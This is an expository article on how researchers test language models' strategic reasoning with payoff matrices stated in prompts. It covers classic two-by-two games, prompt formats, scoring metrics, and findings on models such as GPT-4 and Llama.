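# Testing the strategic reasoning of language models with payoffs stated in the prompt

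## Games, payoffs and the steps of a strategic choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose, as in chess, wage bargaining and arms races. Since about 2023, researchers have used its smallest games to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher picks a game, writes into the prompt how many points each player gets for each combination of actions, asks the model for an action and records the answer. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* and report that models such as GPT-4 often missed the best action even in games with two players and two actions each. To judge whether such a result measures strategic reasoning or something narrower, we need to know what a strategic choice consists of.

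### The Prisoner's Dilemma, cell by cell

The best-known small game began as an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each may stay silent or confess. Silence helps the partner, so game theorists call it "cooperate"; confession is "defect". Here is one version with numbers:

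| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each number is a payoff, a measure of how good an outcome is for one player, with Row's payoff written first. The table is a payoff matrix. The four numbers are traditionally called the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0).

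If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defecting is Row's best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff against what the other player is expected to do. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is again the best response. An action that is a best response whatever the others do is called a dominant action. Defecting is therefore dominant for Row and, because the table is symmetric, for Column too.

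A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. We can find one by checking each cell for a player who would gain by switching. At (3, 3), Row can move up to 5 by defecting, and so can Column. At (0, 5), Row can move from 0 to 1, and at (5, 0), Column can do the same. At (1, 1), either player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer (3, 3).

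The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player in this game needs to know only its own payoffs, because its best action is the same whatever the other player does. A model can therefore answer correctly in a test without considering its opponent.

### Other games from the same four numbers

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the game in which T > R > P > S. Ordering these four payoffs differently can change which choice is best for a player.

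| Game | Order | T, R, P, S | Best response to cooperation | Best response to defection | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | defect | defect | both defect |
| Chicken (Snowdrift) | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | defect | cooperate | one of each, either way round |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | cooperate | defect | both cooperate, or both defect |
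| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 3, 5, 0, 1 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |

Chicken is named after two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result is that neither does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag pays off only if the partner hunts it too. Harmony is hardly a dilemma, because cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on these three games and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's examples, all four games use the same payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2 points in different positions, so a model can't tell them apart from the numbers alone.

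In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, neither action is dominant, so a player needs to estimate what the other will do. In both games, the payoffs in the table happen to make the two actions equally good when the other player has a one-in-three chance of cooperating. If that chance is higher, cooperating is better in the Stag Hunt and defecting is better in Chicken.

In Battle of the Sexes, the players also disagree about which equilibrium is better. A couple want to spend the evening together, but Row prefers the concert and Column prefers the football match.

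| | Column: concert | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: concert** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both (concert, concert) and (football, football) are equilibria, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between them. In a third equilibrium, the players use a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. Each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet only 48% of the time, and each gets 1.2 points on average, less than either would get by always giving in to the other.

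Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins a point from Column if the sides match, and Column wins a point from Row if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. For any fixed pair of sides, the loser would do better by switching. But if both players choose heads with probability one half, each averages zero and neither can do better by changing strategy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies, in which players randomise, are allowed.

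The half-and-half answer is easy to remember, and easy to get wrong when the numbers move. Let a match on heads pay Row 3 instead of 1, still at Column's expense. One might expect Row to show heads more often. In equilibrium Row shows heads only one time in three, because a Row who favoured heads would drive Column to tails. Row then averages a third of a point whatever Column does:

- against heads, 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3
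- against tails, −1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3

For zero-sum games, researchers can also measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the total the two players could gain by each switching to a best response. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) use exploitability to train models.

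The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, but only the order of the payoffs determines whether an action is dominant. Replacing 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 500, 4, 3 and −2 therefore still gives a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Four steps

A player who can handle all of these games has to do four things:

1. establish what each player stands to gain or lose from each combination of actions;
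2. predict what the others will do;
3. calculate the best response to that prediction;
4. act on the calculation under some objective, such as collecting as many points as possible for oneself.

Theorists draw the lines in slightly different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* asks a rational player to rank outcomes, to work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and to select the action that brings the best one given what the others do. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, speak of desire, belief and optimal action, and put them into one formula. In plain notation, the player chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

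Σ p(b) × u(a, b)

where *b* runs over the other player's possible actions, p(b) is the probability the player gives to each, and u(a, b) is the player's own payoff. Take the Stag Hunt above and a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.4. Cooperating is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.0, defecting 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the player should cooperate. Lower the estimate to 0.3 and the values become 1.5 and 1.6. A small error in prediction has reversed the correct action, with no fault in the arithmetic.

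Separating the steps is useful because models don't do equally well on all of them. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a game in which the opponent has a dominant action and the model does not, so the model must read the opponent's payoffs before its own. GPT-4 correctly predicted the opponent's action in 95 to 100% of trials, but when then asked for its own action, it chose the best response in only 60 to 75%. When the researchers told it what the opponent would do, it chose correctly every time. GPT-4 is now an old model and these percentages are out of date, but recording only its final choices would not have shown where the errors arose.

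More recent work finds a similar gap between estimating an opponent's strategy and acting on it in newer, fairly small models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-by-two games, and trained simple statistical probes to recover an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. A best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The models were told to answer with only a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and the gap may well be narrower where models reason at length.

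However, long reasoning does not correct a bad prediction. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's belief about its opponent separately from its choice of action in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, so cooperation is the best reply over many rounds. The model was unsure who it was facing, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 before reasoning to 0.73 afterwards.

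### Why experimenters write the payoffs down

Stated payoffs are payoffs written into the prompt as numbers, in a table or in sentences. A typical prompt from Sobotka and colleagues describes four outcomes in sentences. If both players choose A, the model gets 4.2 points and the other player gets 6.5. If the model chooses A and the other player chooses B, they get 4.4 and 8.9. If the model chooses B and the other player chooses A, they get 9.6 and 3.8. If both choose B, they get 7.9 and 5.3. The game has no famous name, but anyone can check that B is dominant for both players. The prompt adds that every player wants to maximise its points.

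Such a prompt completes the first step for the model by stating what each player wants and how much. Here it also supplies an objective. The model still has to predict, calculate and act on the result, but it does not have to do incentive inference, which means working out from a description or from experience what each player gains or loses by each action. Negotiators usually have to do this unaided, so critics think stated payoffs make the models look more capable than they are.

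One good reason to state payoffs in the prompt is control. A researcher can change one payoff while holding everything else fixed, and can give two models exactly the same game. If a story has no numbers, people can reasonably disagree about its incentives, so an answer scored as wrong may be right for the game as the model understood it.

Numerical payoffs also let the experimenter score a model's choices. Once the payoffs and the opponent's strategy are fixed, the best response can be calculated, so Sobotka and colleagues could compare each model's earnings with its maximum expected earnings. When a game has several equilibria, as Battle of the Sexes does, identifying a right answer requires a prediction of the opponent's play or some further rule.

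Behavioural game theorists study how people play small games with controlled information and incentives, and researchers who hope to use models as stand-ins for human subjects want to run the same games. People do not always play the equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in what the experimenter intends as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, people tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect over some number of rounds, probably because the dilemmas of everyday life are usually repeated with the same partners. A model that cooperates may therefore seem irrational by the standards of the theory even though it is behaving like a person new to the game.

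### Points and preferences

Human subjects in economics experiments commonly earn money that depends on their choices. A language model gets nothing for the points it scores, which shows that the payoffs in a table can differ from what a player cares about.

In game theory, a player's payoff stands for everything that player values, selfish or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one who wants only to feed starving children in Calcutta and another who wants only to feed those in Bogotá. They can still face a Prisoner's Dilemma over where an aid agency sends its money. In an experiment, however, the payoffs are points or dollars, and the player may value other things too.

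If each player counts the other's points as worth some fraction of its own, the game can change. With a fraction of one half, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at the top of this section is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to each player, defecting alone 5, cooperating alone 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5, which is the ordering of Chicken. Above two thirds, cooperating becomes dominant. So if a model cooperates when shown the original table, we can't tell from that choice alone whether it got the arithmetic wrong or calculated correctly for a player who gives weight to the other's points.

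The economist Jörgen Weibull complained that researchers who run experiments on people specify the rules with care but "simply hypothesize subjects' preferences" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Inferring payoffs from choices would make whatever a player picks, by definition, what it preferred, so no choice could be a mistake and there would be nothing left to test. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) rejects the idea on other grounds too, holding that a strict tie between payoffs and choices is conceptually impossible in game theory.

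An experimenter can assign a language model a preference in the prompt and check whether its choices follow it, which is hardly possible with people. Fan and colleagues did this with the dictator game, in which one player picks between two divisions of money and the other must accept. If the options are $300 each or $500 for itself and $100 for the other, a player told to value equality should take the even split, and one told to value its own income should take the $500. The player doesn't have to predict what the other will do, so errors point to a problem with the objective or the arithmetic. GPT-3, a weak model even in 2023, made no mistakes when told to favour itself, but when told to favour the other player, it chose accordingly once in thirty tries.

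## Turning a payoff matrix into a prompt and an answer into a score

Language models take in text, so a researcher must first write the payoff matrix in words or symbols, then decide what to tell the model about its goal, identify the action chosen in each reply, and convert the actions into a percentage score. How the researcher does each step affects what the score means.

### One test from matrix to move

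Akata, Schulz and colleagues described an early test of this kind in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). The preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the revised version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, added Claude 2 and Llama 2. The results describe models that are now old, but researchers still build tests in much the same way.

In their version of Battle of the Sexes, Row gets 10 points and Column 7 if both choose football. If both choose ballet, Row gets 7 and Column 10, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The researchers replaced the two activities with the letters J and F, so that the words would not influence the choice, and wrote one sentence for each cell of the matrix. Each sentence names an action for the model and one for the other player, then gives the points each wins. The prompt begins by explaining that the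 game lasts ten rounds with the same partner and ends by asking which option the model chooses. The model playing the other role gets the same text with the two players' payoffs swapped.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Akata and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply and took whichever of J and F had the higher probability as the model's choice. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens, to 0. After each round, they added a sentence to both prompts giving the two choices and the points, and asked again. This growing list was the only information a model had about its opponent.

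A one-letter answer leaves no room for written reasoning. At temperature 0, the model also can't randomise, because the same prompt produces the same letter. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to play heads half the time, a model that gave heads a probability of 0.51 would have the same recorded answer as one that gave it 0.99.

### How GPT-4 played

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The models played each other and three fixed strategies: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Against the last of these, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, scored 0, and defected in the remaining nine. The researchers call this unforgiving. GPT-4 earned 90 points this way and would have earned 72 by cooperating in every round. However, the two players' combined score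 was 100 instead of the 154 they would have reached if GPT-4 had kept cooperating.

Against the opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in every round and earned 80 points, 20 fewer than it would have earned by always defecting. A player trying only to maximize its own points would have defected against both opponents. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it in advance that its opponent would defect once and then cooperate. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection.

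Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 generally played better than all the other agents. But in their table of points for the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 averaged about 73 points a game across the eight opponents, below Claude 2 at about 79 and the strategy of always defecting at 80.

In Battle of the Sexes, people who play repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers added an opponent that alternates between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, matching the opponent in five rounds out of ten and earning 50 points. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then alternated from the fifth round and matched the opponent in eight rounds, which comes to 71 points by the stated payoffs. In a further experiment, 195 people also scored higher in Battle of the Sexes against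 the version that predicted first, but their average scores against the two versions hardly differed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers broadly surveyed two-by-two games, sorted them into six families, and then chose these two for a closer look. They scored each model by dividing its points by what it would have earned if both players had always chosen the outcome best for that model.

| Family | What the games have in common | Runs | GPT-4's score |
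|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both players | 324 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma family | The equilibrium is worse for both than some other outcome | 63 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always come out ahead | 171 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No equilibrium without randomising | 162 | 0.806 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 396 | 0.798 |
| Second best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 108 | 0.763 |

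The runs add up to 1,224. Three models make nine ordered pairs, counting each model's games against itself, so the runs cover 136 games. But Akata and colleagues also give the number of games as 144, which is how many two-by-two games exist if each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. The journal version keeps both figures, and it still counts runs for three models although it tests five, which would make 25 ordered pairs and 3,400 runs. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses the same 144 games, divides them into 108 with one pure-strategy equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. The cyclic family has 162 runs, or 18 games, so it seems complete, and the eight missing games must belong to other families.

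### Other ways to write the payoffs

Sentences are wordy but hard to misread, because each one names both actions and both payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues use them too. In one variant, they list two complete sets of payoffs and explain that the opponent is one of two types, which determines both its strategy and which payoffs apply. The prompt doesn't specify the opponent's type.

A table is shorter, but the model has to keep track of which number is its own payoff and which column stands for which action of the opponent. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in two lines, one of which is "Defect: (5,0) | (1,1)". Tables also grow quickly with the number of players. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) has four players: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist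 and a citizen. With two strategies each, the table needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 lines, and a player must compare eight pairs of payoffs to check whether a strategy is dominant, instead of two pairs in a two-player game.

Nie and colleagues reduce each game to a grid with one number per cell, which is enough because the games are zero-sum and Column's payoff is Row's with the sign reversed. The model replies in JSON with two lists of probabilities, one for each player. This format lets it give a mixed strategy, which it couldn't do by answering with a single letter. Because the model fills in both lists, it is solving the game rather than playing against an opponent.

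*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) stores the payoff matrix in a JSON file, which its software turns into an ordinary written description before the model sees it. Its Prisoner's Dilemma uses penalties instead of points. Two defectors get a penalty of 6 each, and two cooperators get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Lower numbers are better, so defecting is dominant. If a model mistook the penalties for rewards, cooperating would look dominant, because it would earn 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. A model that cooperates may therefore be generous, or it may have misread the penalties as rewards.

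In October 2026, Gao and Raffo (2026) asked in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* whether small open models could stand in for human subjects. Five models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with a partner presented as changing. The prompt calls the actions Blue and Yellow. It still states the payoffs in sentences, on four short lines, and still requires a one-letter answer. The researchers discarded any reply that wasn't exactly one character and repeated the prompt.

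The four lines give only the model's own points: 3 if both players choose Blue, 0 if it chooses Blue and the opponent chooses Yellow, 4 if it chooses Yellow and the opponent chooses Blue, and 1 if both choose Yellow. From these points the model can work out that Yellow, the colour for defecting, is dominant. But the opponent's half of the payoff matrix is missing and might be quite different, so the model can't predict the opponent's choice or tell whether the players face a dilemma.

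### Stating the goal

Akata and colleagues' basic prompt contains no instruction to maximise anything. The only hint of a goal is that the players "win" points. So when GPT-4 gives up 20 points against an opponent that always cooperates, we can't be sure that it made a mistake. When the researchers added an explicit goal in one of their checks, GPT-4 was just as unforgiving.

Later researchers have mostly stated a goal, but the goals differ. Sobotka and colleagues tell the model that every player's goal is to maximise points, which also gives it a reason to expect the opponent to avoid bad moves. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, a standing instruction before the game describes the model as "a rational agent" and asks it to maximise its own cumulative payoff over many rounds. Specifying many rounds matters because an action that loses points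 now may earn more later if the opponent responds to it.

The same prompt also includes the Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of matching pennies, so a model could play the equilibrium by copying it. The researchers acknowledge this confound. Their prompt for Battle of the Sexes does not include an equilibrium.

Buscemi and colleagues set each agent's goal by giving it a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality. They ran ten-round games in five languages on four models available in February 2025, for a total of 72,000 decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish agents got high penalties that varied little, as one would expect if both defect. But a model can defect because of the word "selfish", without comparing the payoffs.

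*When Identity Overrides Incentives* assigns roles to the players, and one variant of the prompt adds the line "maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix" without changing the game. Comparing responses with and without that line can show whether a model was ignoring the payoffs because of its role or was unable to use them.

Gao and Raffo tell the model to choose solely to maximise its total points, but they also tell it that it is a human with "limited ability to compute optimal strategies". A model that always defects follows the first instruction, but one that cooperates half the time may be imitating such a human fairly well, so it is hard to say what a wrong answer would be. Gao and Raffo don't need to define one, since they compare the models with people and not with an equilibrium.

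### Five scores for the same play

Most tests of this kind use one or more of five scores:

- **Share of the maximum** is a player's points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted in its favour.
- **Best-response accuracy** is the share of its choices that were best responses to the opponent.
- **Nash accuracy** is the share of cases in which the choices match a Nash equilibrium.
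- **Utilitarian accuracy**, the main measure of Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, is the share of cases in which the choices give the highest total payoff.
- **Cooperation rate** is the share of a player's choices that are cooperative, with no judgement about whether they should be.

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row can earn at most 5 points a round, or 50 in all. In the table, each round is scored separately, and best-response accuracy and cooperation rate are calculated from Row's choices.

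| Play over ten rounds | Row's points | Share of maximum | Best-response accuracy | Nash accuracy | Utilitarian accuracy | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 10 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Row always defects, Column always cooperates | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Row cooperates nine times and then defects, Column plays tit-for-tat | 32 | 64% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

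Two players who always defect play the equilibrium in every round, and each earns 10 of a possible 50 points. Two players who always cooperate earn 30 each, although neither ever makes a best response. Row can earn all 50 points only if Column cooperates against its own interest in all ten rounds, so a score of 100% depends at least as much on the opponent's naivety as on the player's skill.

For the same reason, scores given as a share of the maximum are hard to compare across games. In the example matrices that Akata and colleagues print for their six families, each player's payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two players who chose at random would average 2.5 out of 4, a score of 0.625, so Llama 2's overall 0.697 is not far above chance. GPT-4's lowest score in the family table is 0.763, for second-best games. Both players do well in these games by settling for their second-best outcome, which is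 worth 3 out of 4, or 0.75, so GPT-4 may have played this family about as well as anyone could.

The last row of the worked example shows a problem with scoring rounds one at a time. Tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round, so Row would earn only 14 points by always defecting, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Cooperating until the final round and then defecting earns 32, the most that any sequence of moves can earn. Row's ten choices are therefore a best response over the whole game, but a round-by-round count marks nine of them as errors.

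The length of the game can also change which play counts as an equilibrium. If both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round, and that it cooperated throughout when playing a copy of itself.

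If the end is uncertain, the argument has no last round to start from. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and defects forever after. Cooperating then earns 3 points a round, which over the expected length of the game comes to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

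3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the games last thirty rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round. It would be wrong to count every cooperative choice in such a game as a departure from equilibrium.

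That study avoids the difficulty by pitting the model against five fixed strategies and scoring it by the best action against each. Defecting is best against an opponent that always cooperates, always defects or flips a coin. Cooperating is best against tit-for-tat and, as long as the model hasn't yet defected, against an opponent that never forgives a defection. Each choice therefore has a definite right answer, but the model can reach it for the wrong reason. Against the coin-flipper, the model identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time, yet by the end of its reasoning it gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. It tended to defect when unsure, which was the right action against this opponent.

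Buscemi and colleagues instead score how steady a model is. One component, sensitivity to payoffs, is the difference between a model's choices in a harsh version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and its choices in a mild one, where mutual cooperation saves more compared with mutual defection. They treat a higher value as worse, so a model that ignored the payoffs would get a perfect result on this component, as would a model that read them correctly and always chose the dominant action.

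Gao and Raffo's results show how far the scores can diverge. With a fixed partner, Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 of a possible 400 points. It therefore earned 75% of the maximum and had a utilitarian accuracy of 100%, but its Nash accuracy was zero if we score each round separately. Phi Mini defected more than any other model and earned the least, 177 points. Human players averaged 212 in the earlier experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison.

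Qwen fails as an imitation of people, because the humans cooperated only 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50.0%) than with fixed ones (28.0%), the opposite of the human pattern. Averaging the two conditions obscures this difference, because it gives similar rates of 39% for Phi and 42% for the humans.

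## Predicting the other player and calculating a best response

Even when a prompt states the payoffs and the goal, a model has to predict what the other player will do and calculate the best response to that prediction. In 2023, models did this badly when researchers asked for an immediate answer, but very well after being shown how. The good results are easy to overrate because the researchers also told the model how its opponent would think.

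### A procedure taught by example

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI code model that is now long out of date, on seven kinds of two-by-two game. Five were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and a lopsided version of matching pennies. The other two were Deadlock, a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players do better if both defect, and Market Entry, in which entering a market is profitable only if the competitor stays out. Each kind had five sets of payoffs, for 35 games in total. An answer was correct if it was the best response to the opponent's action.

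| Prompt | Both move at once (of 35) | One moves first (of 35) | Two stages (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10 | 21 | 9 |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Two solved games, answers only | 13 | 25 | 8 |
| Two solved games with full reasoning | 35 | 35 | 27 |
| Same, without the search steps | 23 | 26 | 15 |
| Same, without the value steps | 31 | 24 | 14 |

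Guessing between two actions would get about half of the 35 games right. In the games where both players move at once, "think step by step" only matched guessing, and the plain question did worse, with a score of 10. A habit of giving the first option might explain that score. In the seven example matrices that Gandhi and colleagues print, the second action is correct in five games, the first is correct in one, and the two are equally good in the Stag Hunt. If the other payoff sets follow the same pattern and ties count as correct, always choosing the first action would score exactly 10, and always choosing the second would score 30. The much smaller text-curie-001 scored 27 whether or not the solved games included their reasoning, so a model can score fairly well on this test without using any strategy.

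The solved games were simpler than the test games, but their reasoning spelled out a complete procedure. We can follow it on the Battle of the Sexes matrix from the same paper, where the model plays Gopher and the opponent is Bob:

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gopher: a1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Gopher: a2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

1. Average Bob's payoffs for each of his actions. For b1 the average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and for b2 it is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.
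2. Assume that Bob takes the action with the higher average, b2.
3. Look up Gopher's payoffs against b2, which are 0 for a1 and 1 for a2.
4. Play a2.

The search steps list the outcomes each action can lead to, and the value steps calculate and compare what those outcomes are worth to a player. Leaving out either made the model less reliable, most of all in the two-stage games, where the players go on to a second game only if both choose their second action in the first. To choose well at the start, the model has to work out what the second game would be worth. Without either set of steps, it got only about half of these games right.

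### An opponent described in advance

The correct answer depends on the assumption in step 2. The payoffs alone don't settle which equilibrium to play in Battle of the Sexes, but Gandhi and colleagues told the model that its opponent was naive, meaning that Bob picks the action with the highest average payoff without considering Gopher's reasoning. Under that assumption, a2 is the only correct answer. The assumption also gives a single correct answer in the lopsided matching pennies, where the equilibrium requires both players to randomise.

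If Bob also followed the taught procedure, he would expect Gopher to choose a1, because its average of 1 is higher than the 0.5 for a2, and he would choose b1. Gopher would play a2 at the same time, and both would get nothing. The perfect score of 35 therefore shows that code-davinci-002 could carry out a taught procedure on stated numbers when told what type of opponent it faced.

The model could also apply the taught reasoning to goals it had seen no example of. In both solved games the players maximise their own payoffs, but Gandhi and colleagues tested the model with other goals, described only in the instruction. When the goal was to help an opponent who was maximising its own payoff, the model got 1 of 35 right with the plain question and all 35 with the taught reasoning. It got 33 right with an invented goal called "daxity", the difference between a player's payoff and the opponent's.

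One experiment in the same paper withheld the other player's payoffs. In the bargaining game Deal or No Deal, two players split some books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. The examples taught the model to keep a tally of what its partner asked for. If the partner asks for no books, three of the four hats and the only ball, the tally rises by 0 for books, 0.75 for hats and 1 for balls. The model then offers to give up the items that its partner seems to want most and that the model itself values least. Playing three games each against 11 people, the model averaged 7.6 points, compared with 6.7 without the tally and 4.8 with examples that contained no reasoning. The model had to work out its partner's priorities from the partner's offers, which is a modest form of incentive inference. However, the sample is small, and the researchers had again supplied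 the method.

### Desire, belief and action tested separately

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, without teaching them first. They used a separate game to test each part of a rational choice: the dictator game for desire, Rock-Paper-Scissors for belief and a ring-network game for action.

Each model played the dictator game under four assigned preferences: equality, the highest joint income, its own income and the other player's income. Each preference had a matching division of the money, which the model had to choose over each of the other three divisions ten times, for a total of 120 trials per model. GPT-4 made one mistake, GPT-3.5 made seven and GPT-3 made 47, all under the instructions to favour joint income or the other player's income. In one case, GPT-3.5 mistook the division with the highest joint income for the one that paid the other player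 most. The arithmetic is trivial, so the models seem to have had trouble ranking outcomes by an unusual goal.

In the test of belief, the models played ten-round games of Rock-Paper-Scissors against opponents with simple habits. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so random play averages 1 point a round. Against an opponent that never changed its move, GPT-4 played correctly after about three rounds, while GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-4 also improved from round to round against opponents that cycled through two or three moves. GPT-3.5 described one such cycle correctly but then concluded that the opponent was following no pattern.

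All three models did poorly against opponents with other habits. One opponent copied the model's previous move, so the model could have won every round after the first by playing whatever beat its own last move, but even GPT-4 had only a slight advantage. Another opponent played one move with probability 0.7 and the other two with probability 0.15 each. If the favoured move is rock, always playing paper earns an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.55 points a round, but the models scored about the same as random guessing. Ten rounds leave little time to notice a bias that size, so the failure against the copying opponent is better evidence of a weakness in the models.

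The ring-network game tests whether a model acts on its prediction of the other player's move. GPT-4 predicted its opponent's dominant action almost perfectly but often failed to choose the best response unless Fan and colleagues supplied the prediction. When they asked only for an action, without a prediction first, GPT-4 was right in 2 of 80 trials. Random guessing would have been right in about 40, so GPT-4 was following some consistent but wrong line of reasoning.

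GPT-3.5's errors are easier to explain. It predicted the opponent's action correctly in at least 95% of trials, but then chose its own action correctly in 60 to 65% of them when its two actions had equal average payoffs, and in 25 to 35% when the wrong action had the higher average. It seems to have gone back to averaging over both of the opponent's actions, as the naive Bob does, even though it had just ruled one out. Averaging can't explain why GPT-4 failed almost completely when asked directly, because it failed even when the averages were equal. When GPT-4 chose wrongly after making a prediction, it more often changed the prediction before choosing.

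The models therefore used a correct prediction better when the researchers supplied it than when they had made it themselves. They still did better when asked to predict the other player's action first than when asked only for their own action. Akata and colleagues also found this with GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes.

### From belief to action in newer models

By 2026 the same weakness was smaller in the simplest games but had not disappeared. Sobotka and colleagues generated two-by-two games with random payoffs and compared each model's expected points with what a best response would have earned. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. The opponent's strategy could be estimated by a probe of Llama's internal activity at the moment of choice. Best responses to that estimate would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement, so the information was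 present but Llama made poor use of it.

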